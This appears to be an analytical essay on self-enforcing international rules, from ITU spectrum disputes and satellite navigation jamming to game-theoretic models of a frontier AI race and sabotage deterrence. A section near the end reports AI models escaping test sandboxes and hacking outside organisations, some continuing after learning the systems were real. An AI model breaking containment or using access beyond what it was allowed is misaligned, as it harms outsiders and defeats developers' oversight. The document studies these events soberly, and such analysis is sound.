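In April 2024 Starlink told users in Zimbabwe that the regulator had directed it to disable the service. The government announced the next month that it had approved a licence, and Starlink launched legally in September. The company had a market to gain by complying. In Iran, by contrast, it faces a ban and American sanctions, so the authorities have no realistic business opportunity to offer or withhold. This comparison can't separate the commercial motive from the political one, because the US government was trying to get internet access to protesters in Iran but not in Zimbabwe.

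Norway could put pressure on Starlink in a way that the Board can't. It could make the validity of its filings depend on compliance, or ask the Bureau to cancel them, in which case the networks would lose their filing dates. Norway has unsurprisingly not done this, since it would damage its relations with the United States mostly for Iran's benefit.

In July 2026 Iran again asked the Board to begin suspending Starlink's assignments. According to the ITU, neither Norway nor the United States had replied this time, and the Board repeated that it had no power to do so. The Board also refused to apply stricter rules that the 2023 conference wrote for terminals on moving vehicles, saying that only another conference could extend them to this case.

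Iran then turned to ordinary diplomacy. Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry summoned Norway's ambassador on 4 October. An Iranian official accused the United States and Israel of using Starlink to interfere in Iran. He said Norway had taken no effective action despite Iran's repeated requests, and demanded that it act immediately. More than three and a half years after the first Board meeting, Iran had a published finding in its favour, but there had been no general shutdown of the terminals.

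### Who does the enforcing?

One argument for calling this system enforced, rather than self-enforcing, is that companies have reasons to break the rules and are held back by the threat of losing permission to operate. Swarm had reasons to launch without permission, and it paid a penalty because the FCC could stop its next launch. Many operators would presumably transmit at higher power or skip expensive coordination if they could keep their licences anyway. They are in the same position as the tanker owners who needed a certificate to enter port. A regime that needs regulators, courts and the threat of exclusion does not meet Stein's strict definition of self-enforcement, which counts only harm from the breach itself.

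An agreement between states can still be self-enforcing, in the wider sense that Telser used, even when each state has to police its own companies to keep it. No world authority forces the FCC to fine unlicensed stations or Ofcom to check for interference. They do so mainly because their own countries' phones, aircraft and broadcasters need usable frequencies. Licensed operators also press regulators to act, because a licence is worth much less if others can transmit without one.

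Both descriptions are accurate, because companies and governments face different incentives. Most operators have the rules enforced on them by someone else, but for governments the rules are largely self-enforcing wherever an operator's misconduct would harm the country that licenses it or provoke a neighbour that can respond. Italy's FM stations, which mostly affect listeners abroad, and Starlink's terminals in Iran are exceptions, because in both cases the government with power over the operator bears little of the harm.

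Market access fills part of this gap by giving power to the country where the customers are. It works best for a large country whose market operators want and whose government can stop people from using unlicensed equipment. A small country may have too few customers to influence operators, and even a large one may struggle to enforce its rules if people can buy a terminal abroad and hide it on a roof.

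The World Radiocommunication Conference in Shanghai in 2027 could make the duty in Resolution 22 explicit. Its agenda already includes an item on unauthorised terminals that use low-orbit satellites, and the Board will report on its difficulties with the Starlink case. Any new duty will have to be acceptable to states with large commercial interests in satellites. *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27* (Kane and Scherer, 2026) urges the United States to promote satellite growth at the conference and warns that rivals, including the host, China, will push for rules against American interests.

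A clear rule would remove Norway's stated reason for refusing to act. Regulators elsewhere and Starlink's competitors would also benefit from knowing what an operator must do when it learns of unauthorised terminals. But unless the conference also let the Board suspend an entry when the rule is ignored, Iran would still have to rely on Norway and the United States to switch the terminals off.

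## Deliberate jamming and the limits of self-interest

Italy's FM stations interfere with their neighbours as a side effect of reaching Italian listeners, whereas a jammer transmits in order to interfere. Jamming drowns out a signal, while spoofing sends a false one that receivers mistake for the real one. Either way, the sender wants the victim's reception to fail, so shared harm no longer gives both sides a reason to stop.

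### Why jamming pays

In the 36 MHz example, operator A lost 7 Mbit/s by intruding into B's half of the band, because B's signal interfered with its own. A jammer has no message to deliver, so it loses nothing to B's signal. B's loss of 52 Mbit/s, which did not benefit A, is what a jammer wants. B can't retaliate on the same frequency, because the jammer isn't trying to receive anything there.

Satellite navigation is an easy target. GPS, Galileo and the other global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) transmit from about 20,000 km away, and a GPS signal reaches the ground with only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. If a jammer radiates p watts equally in all directions, a simple antenna at distance d picks up

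P = p × (λ / 4πd)²

where λ is the wavelength, 19 cm for the main civilian GPS signal. One watt from 10 km away arrives as 2.3 × 10⁻¹² watts, about 16,000 times as strong as the satellite's signal. A receiver knows the pattern it is looking for, so suppose that it can cope with interference a thousand times stronger than the signal. One watt will still defeat it at up to 40 km, and 100 watts at up to 400 km. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth protect many receivers on the ground. An airliner at 10 km can be in direct line with a transmitter about 400 km away, although the position of its antenna, on top of the fuselage, gives it some shelter.

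Jamming also harms the state that does it, because its own citizens lose the signal. Since 2016, drivers' phones near the Kremlin have at times shown them at Vnukovo airport, almost 30 km away. But a government may think that making a drone miss is well worth the disruption.

Suppose that jamming is worth g to a government, costs its own people c and costs its neighbours h. If the government gives its neighbours' losses a weight of w, it will jam when

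g > c + wh

The weight w includes anything that makes the government care about the neighbours' losses, such as friendship or fear of retaliation. If g is 10, c is 3 and h is 20, the government will stop only if w is at least 0.35. Between enemies, w may be zero, or negative if the government welcomes the neighbours' losses.

### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves free

No. 15.1 of the Radio Regulations forbids stations to send unnecessary, superfluous, false or misleading signals, or signals without identification. According to *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service (RNSS)*, ITU's web page with the Board's decisions on satellite navigation, jamming breaks the ban on unnecessary or superfluous signals, and spoofing breaks the ban on false or misleading ones. The rule sets no threshold of harm, so the victim doesn't have to prove that the interference was serious.

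Safety services have further protection. Governments recognise in No. 4.10 that radionavigation needs special measures to keep it free from harmful interference. They promise in No. 15.28 to act immediately on interference to distress and flight-safety frequencies. No. 15.37 requires a prompt investigation when a station interferes with any safety service. Article 47 of the ITU Constitution obliges states to prevent false distress, safety and identification signals.

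Under Article 48 of the ITU Constitution, members "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", but these installations must follow the rules on preventing harmful interference "so far as possible". The 1906 convention imposed almost the same requirement on naval and military stations. A government that jams its neighbours can claim that it had no other way to defend itself, and the article doesn't name anyone to decide whether that is true.

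### Broadcasts across the Iron Curtain and to Iran

The Soviet Union began jamming the Voice of America in 1948 and the BBC's Russian service in 1949. It eased off when relations improved and started again in crises. It stopped jamming both stations in 1963, resumed when its troops entered Czechoslovakia in 1968, stopped again in 1973, and resumed in 1980 during the strikes in Poland. The jamming ended in 1987. The Soviet Union stayed in the ITU throughout, and its ships kept using the international distress frequencies.

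Iran similarly jammed satellite television. The BBC started a Persian channel in January 2009, and after the disputed presidential election that June, jamming from Iran disrupted it on Eutelsat's satellites. To jam a television satellite, someone points a dish at it from the ground and transmits on the frequency that carries the programme up to it. The satellite amplifies both signals and sends them down together, so viewers in other countries lose the picture too. In March 2010 the Board urged Iran to find and stop the interference, but new waves of jamming followed, including one in October 2012.

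Iran's state broadcaster also used Eutelsat's satellites. That might have made Iran more careful, but a jammer can target one channel's frequencies without disrupting its own channels. Eutelsat removed the Iranian state channels in October 2012, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the broadcaster's head. The EU's stated reason for the sanctions was human rights abuses, not interference.

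### Satellite navigation around the Baltic

At the end of April 2024, Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, in Estonia, for a month. Two of its aircraft had turned back to Helsinki because interference prevented them from making the GPS-based approach to the airport. Governments around the Baltic later told the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. Most of those flights reached their destinations safely because airliners have other ways to navigate, but their crews had lost one safeguard.

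ICAO counted 36,253 cases of interference between January 2023 and September 2024, and a separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. Yet the Bureau received only 24 reports of interference with satellite navigation from January to early November 2025, according to ITU's *Minutes of the 100th meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026). One report can cover months of interference, so the number of reports to the ITU is a poor guide to how much jamming there is.

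Engineers can locate a jammer by taking bearings, as they do with shortwave stations, or by comparing the times at which its signal reaches different receivers. According to ITU, measurements had traced the Baltic interference to Russian territory by March 2025. The Board discussed the problem at six meetings in a row.

| Meeting | What the Board found or asked for |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Expressed grave concern about jamming and spoofing in general, and about slow replies to reports |
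| March 2025 | Urged Russia to act, since the source was on its territory |
| July 2025 | Noted that Russia had interfered deliberately to protect its infrastructure |
| November 2025 | Again urged Russia to stop |
| March 2026 | Noted that interference was no longer confined to high altitudes and that more of it was affecting mobile phone networks |
| July 2026 | Urged Russia to prevent any transmission that might affect satellite navigation in Lithuania |

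On 17 March 2025 the heads of the ITU, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, issued a joint statement calling on everyone to protect satellite navigation. Four months later the Board noted with great concern that cases were continuing despite the statement. Some of Russia's neighbours had received no answer to their reports, and others only an acknowledgement.

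The sentence about Russia's motive comes from ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 99th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025). The Board listed it among the points it had noted, without citing evidence, so it carries less weight than a court's finding would. But the motive is plausible, because Ukrainian drones have flown hundreds of kilometres to attack oil ports on Russia's Baltic coast, and jamming can throw off those that rely on satellite navigation. The Board nevertheless held that a conflict between two countries could not justify putting lives at risk in countries not party to it.

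However, defence against Ukrainian drones can't explain all of Russia's jamming. Goward (2026), in *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019*, describes research by Zachary Clements, Argyris Kriezis and Todd Humphreys, who traced a powerful source of interference to Russian satellites. The interference began about three years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The jamming was still going on in late 2026. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS, republished a report titled *GPS jamming hits almost all of NATO's eastern flank in one day* (2026), which adds that the jamming may have become more comprehensive. Satellites can also detect some of it. RNTF's *Jamming that even satellites can hear* (2026) cites a Technical University of Denmark paper about interference from the ground and mentions "deaf zones"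 over Europe and Asia.

Russia lost no Master Register entries for jamming its neighbours. But at the July 2025 meeting where the Board noted this deliberate interference, it cancelled all the entries for a Russian satellite network, STATSIONAR-M2, because Russia had not answered letters about whether the network was still operating.

### European satellites and Yamal 402

In 2024 several European countries, including France, Sweden and Luxembourg, complained to the Board about interference with their satellites. Some of it was spoofing that replaced programmes, and families watching BabyTV, a channel for toddlers, saw Russian war videos. ITU reports that Russia investigated but said it had found no equipment that could have replaced the programmes. Sweden saw no more interference of this kind between the Board's March meeting and July 2025.

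Jamming of Sweden's satellites in a different band, around 14 GHz, continued. Measurements traced it to Pionersky, in Russia's Kaliningrad region, and to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Russia suggested that military equipment might be responsible, but refused further meetings until UN bodies outside the ITU had dealt with the "peaceful use" of the European countries' civilian satellites. The Board replied that a state could not make its treaty obligations depend on a matter outside the ITU's scope.

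Russia met France and Sweden online that October. According to ITU records, Russia told both countries that its military installations had caused the interference, and that in the French case they had been protecting civilian facilities. It said it had not intended to harm their satellites. It also offered to help reduce the effects and exchanged contacts with Sweden. Sweden reported that the interference had decreased but not stopped. But Russia would not give details of the stations because Article 48 covered them.

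Russia also argued that the activities of such installations were outside the Board's mandate. C. Beaumier, a member of the Board, answered that Article 48 was not "a blank cheque" to cause harmful interference. The Board could not demand details of a military station, but it could ask a government to stop the interference. The Board agreed that it could consider these cases, according to ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 100th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025).

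This interpretation seems better, because the duty to avoid interference "so far as possible" would have no purpose if Article 48 put every military transmitter beyond discussion. But the argument gained Sweden little, since the Board could still only urge Russia to stop.

France and Sweden had also asked the Board to publish information on their cases, and in July 2025 it agreed. By November the Bureau had drafted a web page, but the Board held it back because talks with Russia were under way. At the same meeting, the Board ordered publication of the page on Starlink in Iran, a case in which Norway was unwilling to enforce the Board's decisions on its operator. The delay was a reasonable way to encourage cooperation, but it also let Russia avoid some embarrassment by attending meetings while the jamming continued.

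Russia has also filed a complaint under the same procedure. In November 2025, it said Ukraine had been deliberately interfering with three of its Yamal communications satellites since March 2022. According to ITU, Ukraine replied that the descriptions were too vague to identify the frequencies and that most of the reports looked out of date. The Board told Russia to check whether the interference was still happening and to send its latest reports.

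Russia wrote to the Board again in March 2026, but the letter arrived late and concerned a subject that was not on the agenda, so the Board postponed it until the summer. By then Russia had narrowed its complaint to interference with one satellite, Yamal 402 at 55° East, since 1 January 2025. It had sent reports on the ITU's form and identified the satellite's recorded frequency assignments. In July the Board urged Ukraine to comply with No. 15.1 and Article 45, two of the provisions it had repeatedly urged Russia to follow.

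Ukraine has an obvious motive to jam Yamal 402, since the satellite carries government or commercial traffic for Russia, which invaded Ukraine. But the evidence for where the interference came from was Russia's own monitoring. The Board told Ukraine to investigate and to act if the interference was continuing, without stating as fact that Ukraine was jamming the satellite.

### Israel, Jordan and Egypt

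Jordan complained to the Board in 2024 that interference from west of its border was disrupting satellite navigation. Egypt later made a similar complaint. In March 2025 Israel said it had found no source on its territory that matched the descriptions. The Bureau then arranged for Israel to meet each of the other two governments on 10 July.

After those meetings, Israel promised to transmit only when there was an imminent and verifiable threat to human life or critical national infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. ITU reports that by November neither Jordan nor Egypt had complained again. The Board thanked Israel and said that its positive attitude, together with cooperation from Jordan and Egypt, had resolved the cases.

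This agreement could work because it met both sides' needs. If Israel had been jamming all day, cutting back to a single 15-minute period would reduce its neighbours' exposure by 99%. Israel would keep most of the protection, as long as it knew when an attack was coming. Russia may find such a limit harder to accept, because small drones can fly low for hours and may approach an oil port on any night of the year.

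The interference also affected Israelis. Alexandre Vallet, the Bureau's space chief, told the Board that Israel's communications ministry was very concerned because so many citizens had complained. The ministry therefore had its own reason to want the army to stop. In the formula, jamming had a high c for Israel, and the 15-minute limit reduced both c and h.

Relations between the governments probably mattered too. Israel has had peace treaties with Egypt since 1979 and with Jordan since 1994, and it relies on both for border security. The Baltic states belong to NATO and send weapons to Ukraine. Russia might not mind disrupting their air traffic even if it mainly wants to stop drones, which would make w low or negative.

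The calmer months after July 2025 may also have helped. Israel's twelve-day war with Iran had ended in June, and a ceasefire in Gaza followed in October, so the army had less reason to jam. War with Iran resumed on 28 February 2026. Neither the Board's March agenda nor its July decisions include a new complaint against Israel. That is encouraging, but Jordan and Egypt may have tolerated more interference during a war or complained privately.

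These differences all push the outcome in the same direction, so comparing the two cases can't show which mattered most. The cases do show that the ITU can help when the jammer has something to gain from restraint. The Bureau brought the sides together, and the July talks led to a rule that was easy to check. The Bureau also offered to bring Russia and the Baltic states together. Lithuania got a meeting in March 2026, but by July it was reporting that the interference had continued and its complaints had gone unanswered.

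### A failed regime or a bounded exception?

One reading of these cases is that states follow the radio rules only until something important is at stake. No. 15.1 is about as clear as a treaty provision can be, and aircraft navigation has some of the strongest protection in the Radio Regulations. Russia still jammed aircraft navigation for years, and the interference spread even as the Board's language grew stronger. The problem extends beyond Russia. In March 2025 the Board was dealing with persistent cases in the Middle East and around the Korean Peninsula as well as in the Baltic. The ITU's secretary-general said reports of interference with satellite navigation were 14% higher in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024.

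On the other reading, jamming is a limited exception, and ordinary coordination continues. Russia still relies on its entries in the Master Register, fills in the forms when it suffers interference and comments on drafts of the ITU's procedural rules. In November 2026 it also sought seats on the ITU Council and on the board that handles satellite interference complaints, as EconoTimes' *Russia Seeks ITU Posts With Influence Over AI and Satellite Complaints* reports, citing Reuters. This participation suggests that Russia values the system, though it might want a seat in order to weaken the complaints against it.

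This evidence shows that jamming has not destroyed the incentive to register and coordinate, but not that the rules restrain Russia when it wants to interfere. Because the Bureau judges each assignment separately, Russia can protect Yamal 402 through the Master Register while jamming receivers in Lithuania.

The exception reading is therefore more accurate about coordination, while the failure reading is more accurate about the protection of safety services in wartime. High stakes alone don't explain the failure, since neighbouring countries usually keep air traffic control frequencies clear, and lives depend on those too. They do so because neither would gain from a collision. The incentive to follow the rules fails when one government wants to block another's signal, or to stop a weapon that uses the same signal as everyone else.

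The exception can also widen. Around the Baltic, interference first affected satellite navigation at high altitude, then spread to lower altitudes and increasingly reached mobile phone networks. If governments came to treat jamming as normal in peacetime, they would have less reason to trust that a properly coordinated frequency would work. There is little sign of that so far in the cases before the Board, most of which involve countries at war or their neighbours.

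In their joint statement of March 2025, the heads of the ITU, ICAO and IMO also asked governments to keep enough older navigation equipment working in case satellite signals failed. Tartu airport in Estonia had already introduced a landing approach that used radio beacons on the ground instead of GPS. Finnair resumed flights there in June 2024, although Russia had not changed its behaviour.

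## Whether frontier AI development punishes those who break the rules

A government that broke an agreement on frontier AI might lose control of what it had built, whereas one that jams satellite navigation can switch the jammer off at any time. Suppose the United States and China agreed to license the largest training runs and limit their size. If secretly training a bigger model were dangerous enough to the country that did it, fear of that model might keep both countries to the agreement without enforcement. Whether it did would depend largely on how dangerous the two governments believed such a model to be.

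### A race with numbers

Countries A and B can each keep to the limit or race to build an AI far more capable than the other's. Winning the race safely is worth 10, and losing it is worth 0. If both keep to the limit, each gets 6. A catastrophe, such as an AI that nobody can control, lowers each country's payoff by 90, whoever built the AI. The numbers are illustrative.

If A races alone and the risk of catastrophe is r, A can expect

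10(1 − r) − 90r = 10 − 100r

A gets more than 6 by racing only if r is below 4%. At 5%, it would get 5, so it does better to keep its promise as long as B does.

If both race, each has less time for precautions, so suppose the risk rises to 7%. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.93 × 5 − 0.07 × 90 = −1.65. If only one country races, the one that keeps to the limit wins nothing but still bears the 5% risk, so its expected value is −4.5.

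| | B keeps to the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the limit | 6, 6 | −4.5, 5 |
| A races | 5, −4.5 | −1.65, −1.65 |

This is a stag hunt, in which each country keeps to the limit if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race. With these payoffs, A should keep to the limit only if it is at least 74% sure that B will too. If B races, A should hold back only if joining in would push the risk above 10%.

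Now suppose the risk is 2%, or 3% if both race. A gets 8 by racing alone. If B races, A gets 2.15 by racing too and −1.8 by standing aside. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B has promised, although both countries would be better off if neither raced. In the tariff game, the prospect of future rounds could solve this problem. The same formula gives a minimum δ of only 0.34 here, but if the winner gains a lasting advantage, there may be no later round in which to punish it.

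Nobody knows the true value of r, so each government acts on its own estimate. If A's leaders put the risk at 2% and B's put it at 5%, A races. B would have kept the agreement, but once A races, B does better by racing too. The agreement fails if either government is optimistic about the risk, or wrongly believes that the other is.

The racing country also ignores most of the damage it may do. At a risk of 3%, A gains 1 by racing alone, while B loses 8.7. If A weighed B's losses even an eighth as heavily as its own, it would keep to the limit. But a rival may give those losses no weight, or even count them as a gain, as with jamming.

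### The case that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would endanger its own survival. They start from two assumptions that supporters of an American race already make: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival.

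If both assumptions are true, rivals have good reason to attack. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might strike data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Secrecy probably wouldn't prevent this, because a project of that size would be visible in its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. If a rival's spies can steal the work, the rival keeps pace and the leader gains little from racing, but if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force.

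A country that got through this stage would have to control a system that could, by assumption, defeat a superpower's armed forces. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely the country would be to fail at this. They argue that such a large advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave less time to develop methods of control. Even success could endanger a democracy, since the few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

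They therefore treat the choice as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that the other will do the same. The game in the table above is also a stag hunt, but it requires 74% confidence, which diplomats would find far harder to provide than 11%.

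Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government would build superintelligence. In it, the United States believes that it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back carries 20%, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10% would reverse the decision, but only if the United States could check that China was complying.

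The argument is weaker for a government that expects AI to bring a large but gradual advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that rivals could keep up in that case, and that a state can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But the same training run can serve both goals. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to verify. That distinction looked doubtful in 2026, when the companies closest to the frontier were also selling their models to the public.

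### The case that the lead matters more

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches a more pessimistic result. In its model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the work, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 after a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams.

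Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team stays behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can't sustain a safety level above Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of a safe result is 20% if the teams are complete enemies (e = 1) and 80% if their enmity is lower (e = 0.25). When two teams are level, competition drives safety to zero.

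*Racing to the precipice* also shows that the danger can increase with more teams and, surprisingly, when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The second finding complicates the design of an agreement, because a government needs to know whether its rival is complying, but an inspection might also reveal that the rival is close to it in capability.

The model leaves out two things that matter for an agreement. Teams can choose how carefully to race, but they can't agree to stop. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than a total defeat, since complete enemies get 0 from either. This second assumption makes racing much more attractive. If a catastrophe counted as 0 instead of −90 in the earlier example, racing alone would be worthwhile at any risk below 40%, not 4%.

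Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, changed both assumptions. States can race or pause, and they may regard losing control as far worse than losing to a rival. The results fall into four groups:

- If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause, whatever the other does.
- If both fear it less than they fear losing, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
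- In between, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- If one state has a clear lead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

The last case does not arise in the symmetrical example, and it would make an agreement hard to sustain. The leader pauses partly because its lead allows it to, while the other state sees the pause as its only chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller and when states are less certain that anyone can build superintelligence.

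They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. In the earlier example, a catastrophe would then need to cause a loss of only about 17, rather than 90, to deter a country from racing alone. But these surveys don't measure what presidents believe. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. That is a reason to examine the 15% figure with some care, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

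Katzke and Futerman seem to be right about what a government should want if it accepts their assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues better explain how teams would behave once a race was under way and nobody expected the others to stop. Their disagreement is mostly about whether leaders would consider a catastrophe both worse than defeat and likely enough to matter.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Even a government that thinks the risk of catastrophe is low may fear an attack on its AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will disable a rival's AI project if it threatens them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. In their view, a state would have reason to act whether it expected the rival to lose control of a powerful AI or to keep control and use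 it.

This is enforcement by retaliation, as with tariffs, but much more violent. The retaliation could begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes.

In the earlier example with a 2% risk, A gets 8 by racing alone. Suppose successful sabotage would leave A with 2, because it would lose its investment. A should then keep to the limit if it thinks sabotage has more than a one in three chance of success.

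But A also has to believe that B would carry out the threat. If sabotage restores B's payoff to 6 when it works and leaves B with −1.8 when it fails, B prefers it to joining the race only if it works more than half the time. Even if it works 80% of the time, a 3% chance of setting off a war that lowers B's payoff by 90 makes joining the race the better choice. (B could also do both.) B might therefore be unwilling to carry out a threat that would deter A if A believed it.

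*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the world may end up with mutual threats of sabotage by default. The precedents it cites include cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied operations against Germany's in the Second World War. The threats are stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and is able to sabotage them. The North Korean case is discouraging because the country built nuclear weapons despite the sabotage.

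*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for deterrence on the grounds that it makes both sides slow down, whereas a race makes both speed up. But it also identifies a serious weakness. If developers protect their projects well enough against spies and hackers, the only remaining threat is a missile strike, and the standoff becomes dangerously unstable. Good security is desirable for other reasons, above all to stop thieves from copying a model, so this weakness could grow as companies improve their security.

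A race could make war more likely for reasons largely unrelated to any particular training run. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it would worsen existing tensions and could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war. A government planning to punish a breach would also have to consider that danger. By comparison, a country that retaliates against radio interference can transmit on its neighbour's frequency for a week and then stop.

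### Test agents that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit security flaws. It had relaxed their safeguards but did not allow them direct access to the internet. The models used a flaw to get online, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke into its servers.

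OpenAI's announcement led its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), Anthropic found three runs in which its models had hacked outside organisations, none of which had noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the company running the tests. Older models carried on even after finding evidence that the systems were real, while the newest one stopped.

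Anthropic saw no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own, so these cases are poor evidence that an AI would turn against its developers. They are better evidence that outsiders get hurt first, since outsiders suffered the break-ins while the developers were embarrassed and had to investigate. Like a radio telescope, Hugging Face could do nothing comparable in return, and Anthropic's victims couldn't complain until Anthropic found the evidence.

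The harm to developers may have grown since then. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If these incidents disrupt a company's own work, it has a selfish reason to slow down. But that reason is no stronger for a company that breaks an international agreement than for one that keeps it, unless breaking the agreement makes incidents more likely.

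### What developers did

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Two months later he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to make the model more reliably aligned with its developers' intentions and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

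*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that Anthropic's pause was a real sacrifice. Amodei wrote that American companies usually stay within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. No agreement required the pause, so Anthropic evidently thought greater safety was worth some loss of speed.

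The delay probably slowed AI development much less than it sounds. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell a real pause from the normal gap between training runs. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false announcement. That may be true of an American company, but a foreign government would want better evidence.

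In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes careful developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

A developer can hold this position and still think the risk is high. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post imagined a company that puts the chance of a good outcome at 80% if it leads and 60% if a rival does. The company would race despite a 20% risk of disaster, because it compares racing with letting a rival race, not with everyone holding back. In the first example, a 20% risk would make racing alone worth −10. Believing in the danger is therefore not enough to sustain an agreement if each developer also believes that it is the safest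 one.

Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar worries. He thinks making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. This is sensible in a stag hunt, because giving up part of the lead can give the other side more confidence, but in a prisoner's dilemma the United States would get nothing in return.

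### What governments believed

On 16 November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an unusually direct warning about AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival, and that no country could contain such risks alone.

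An essay in an authoritative Chinese journal expresses fear of losing control of AI, but it doesn't show that China would limit its training runs. The China analyst Matt Sheehan considers its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But jacquesthibs also notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down and may reflect only the journal's view. The Chinese company Zhipu, meanwhile, wants its next model to train itself entirely.

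Qing Yuan also gives no probability. In the example, a leader who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 10% could both sign the same warning, but only the first would race. Fear also doesn't always lead to trust. Qing Yuan blames export controls and exclusive clubs of countries for damaging cooperation, and in July Zhong Yan had blamed OpenAI's escaped models on America's lax approach to safety. A government that thinks the danger comes from its rival's carelessness may want the rival to stop but see little reason to stop too.

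*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Building a just and reasonable global AI governance system together", 2026), a follow-up on the website of the journal Qiushi (求是网), accepts that full agreement is unlikely soon. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and opposes a single regulatory model for every country.

The American position was mixed too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House's September terms for AI companies as an invitation to press ahead and regulate themselves. Six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it was voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

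After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but these did not include a limit on training. The Treasury secretary added that they wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side had explained how this would work.

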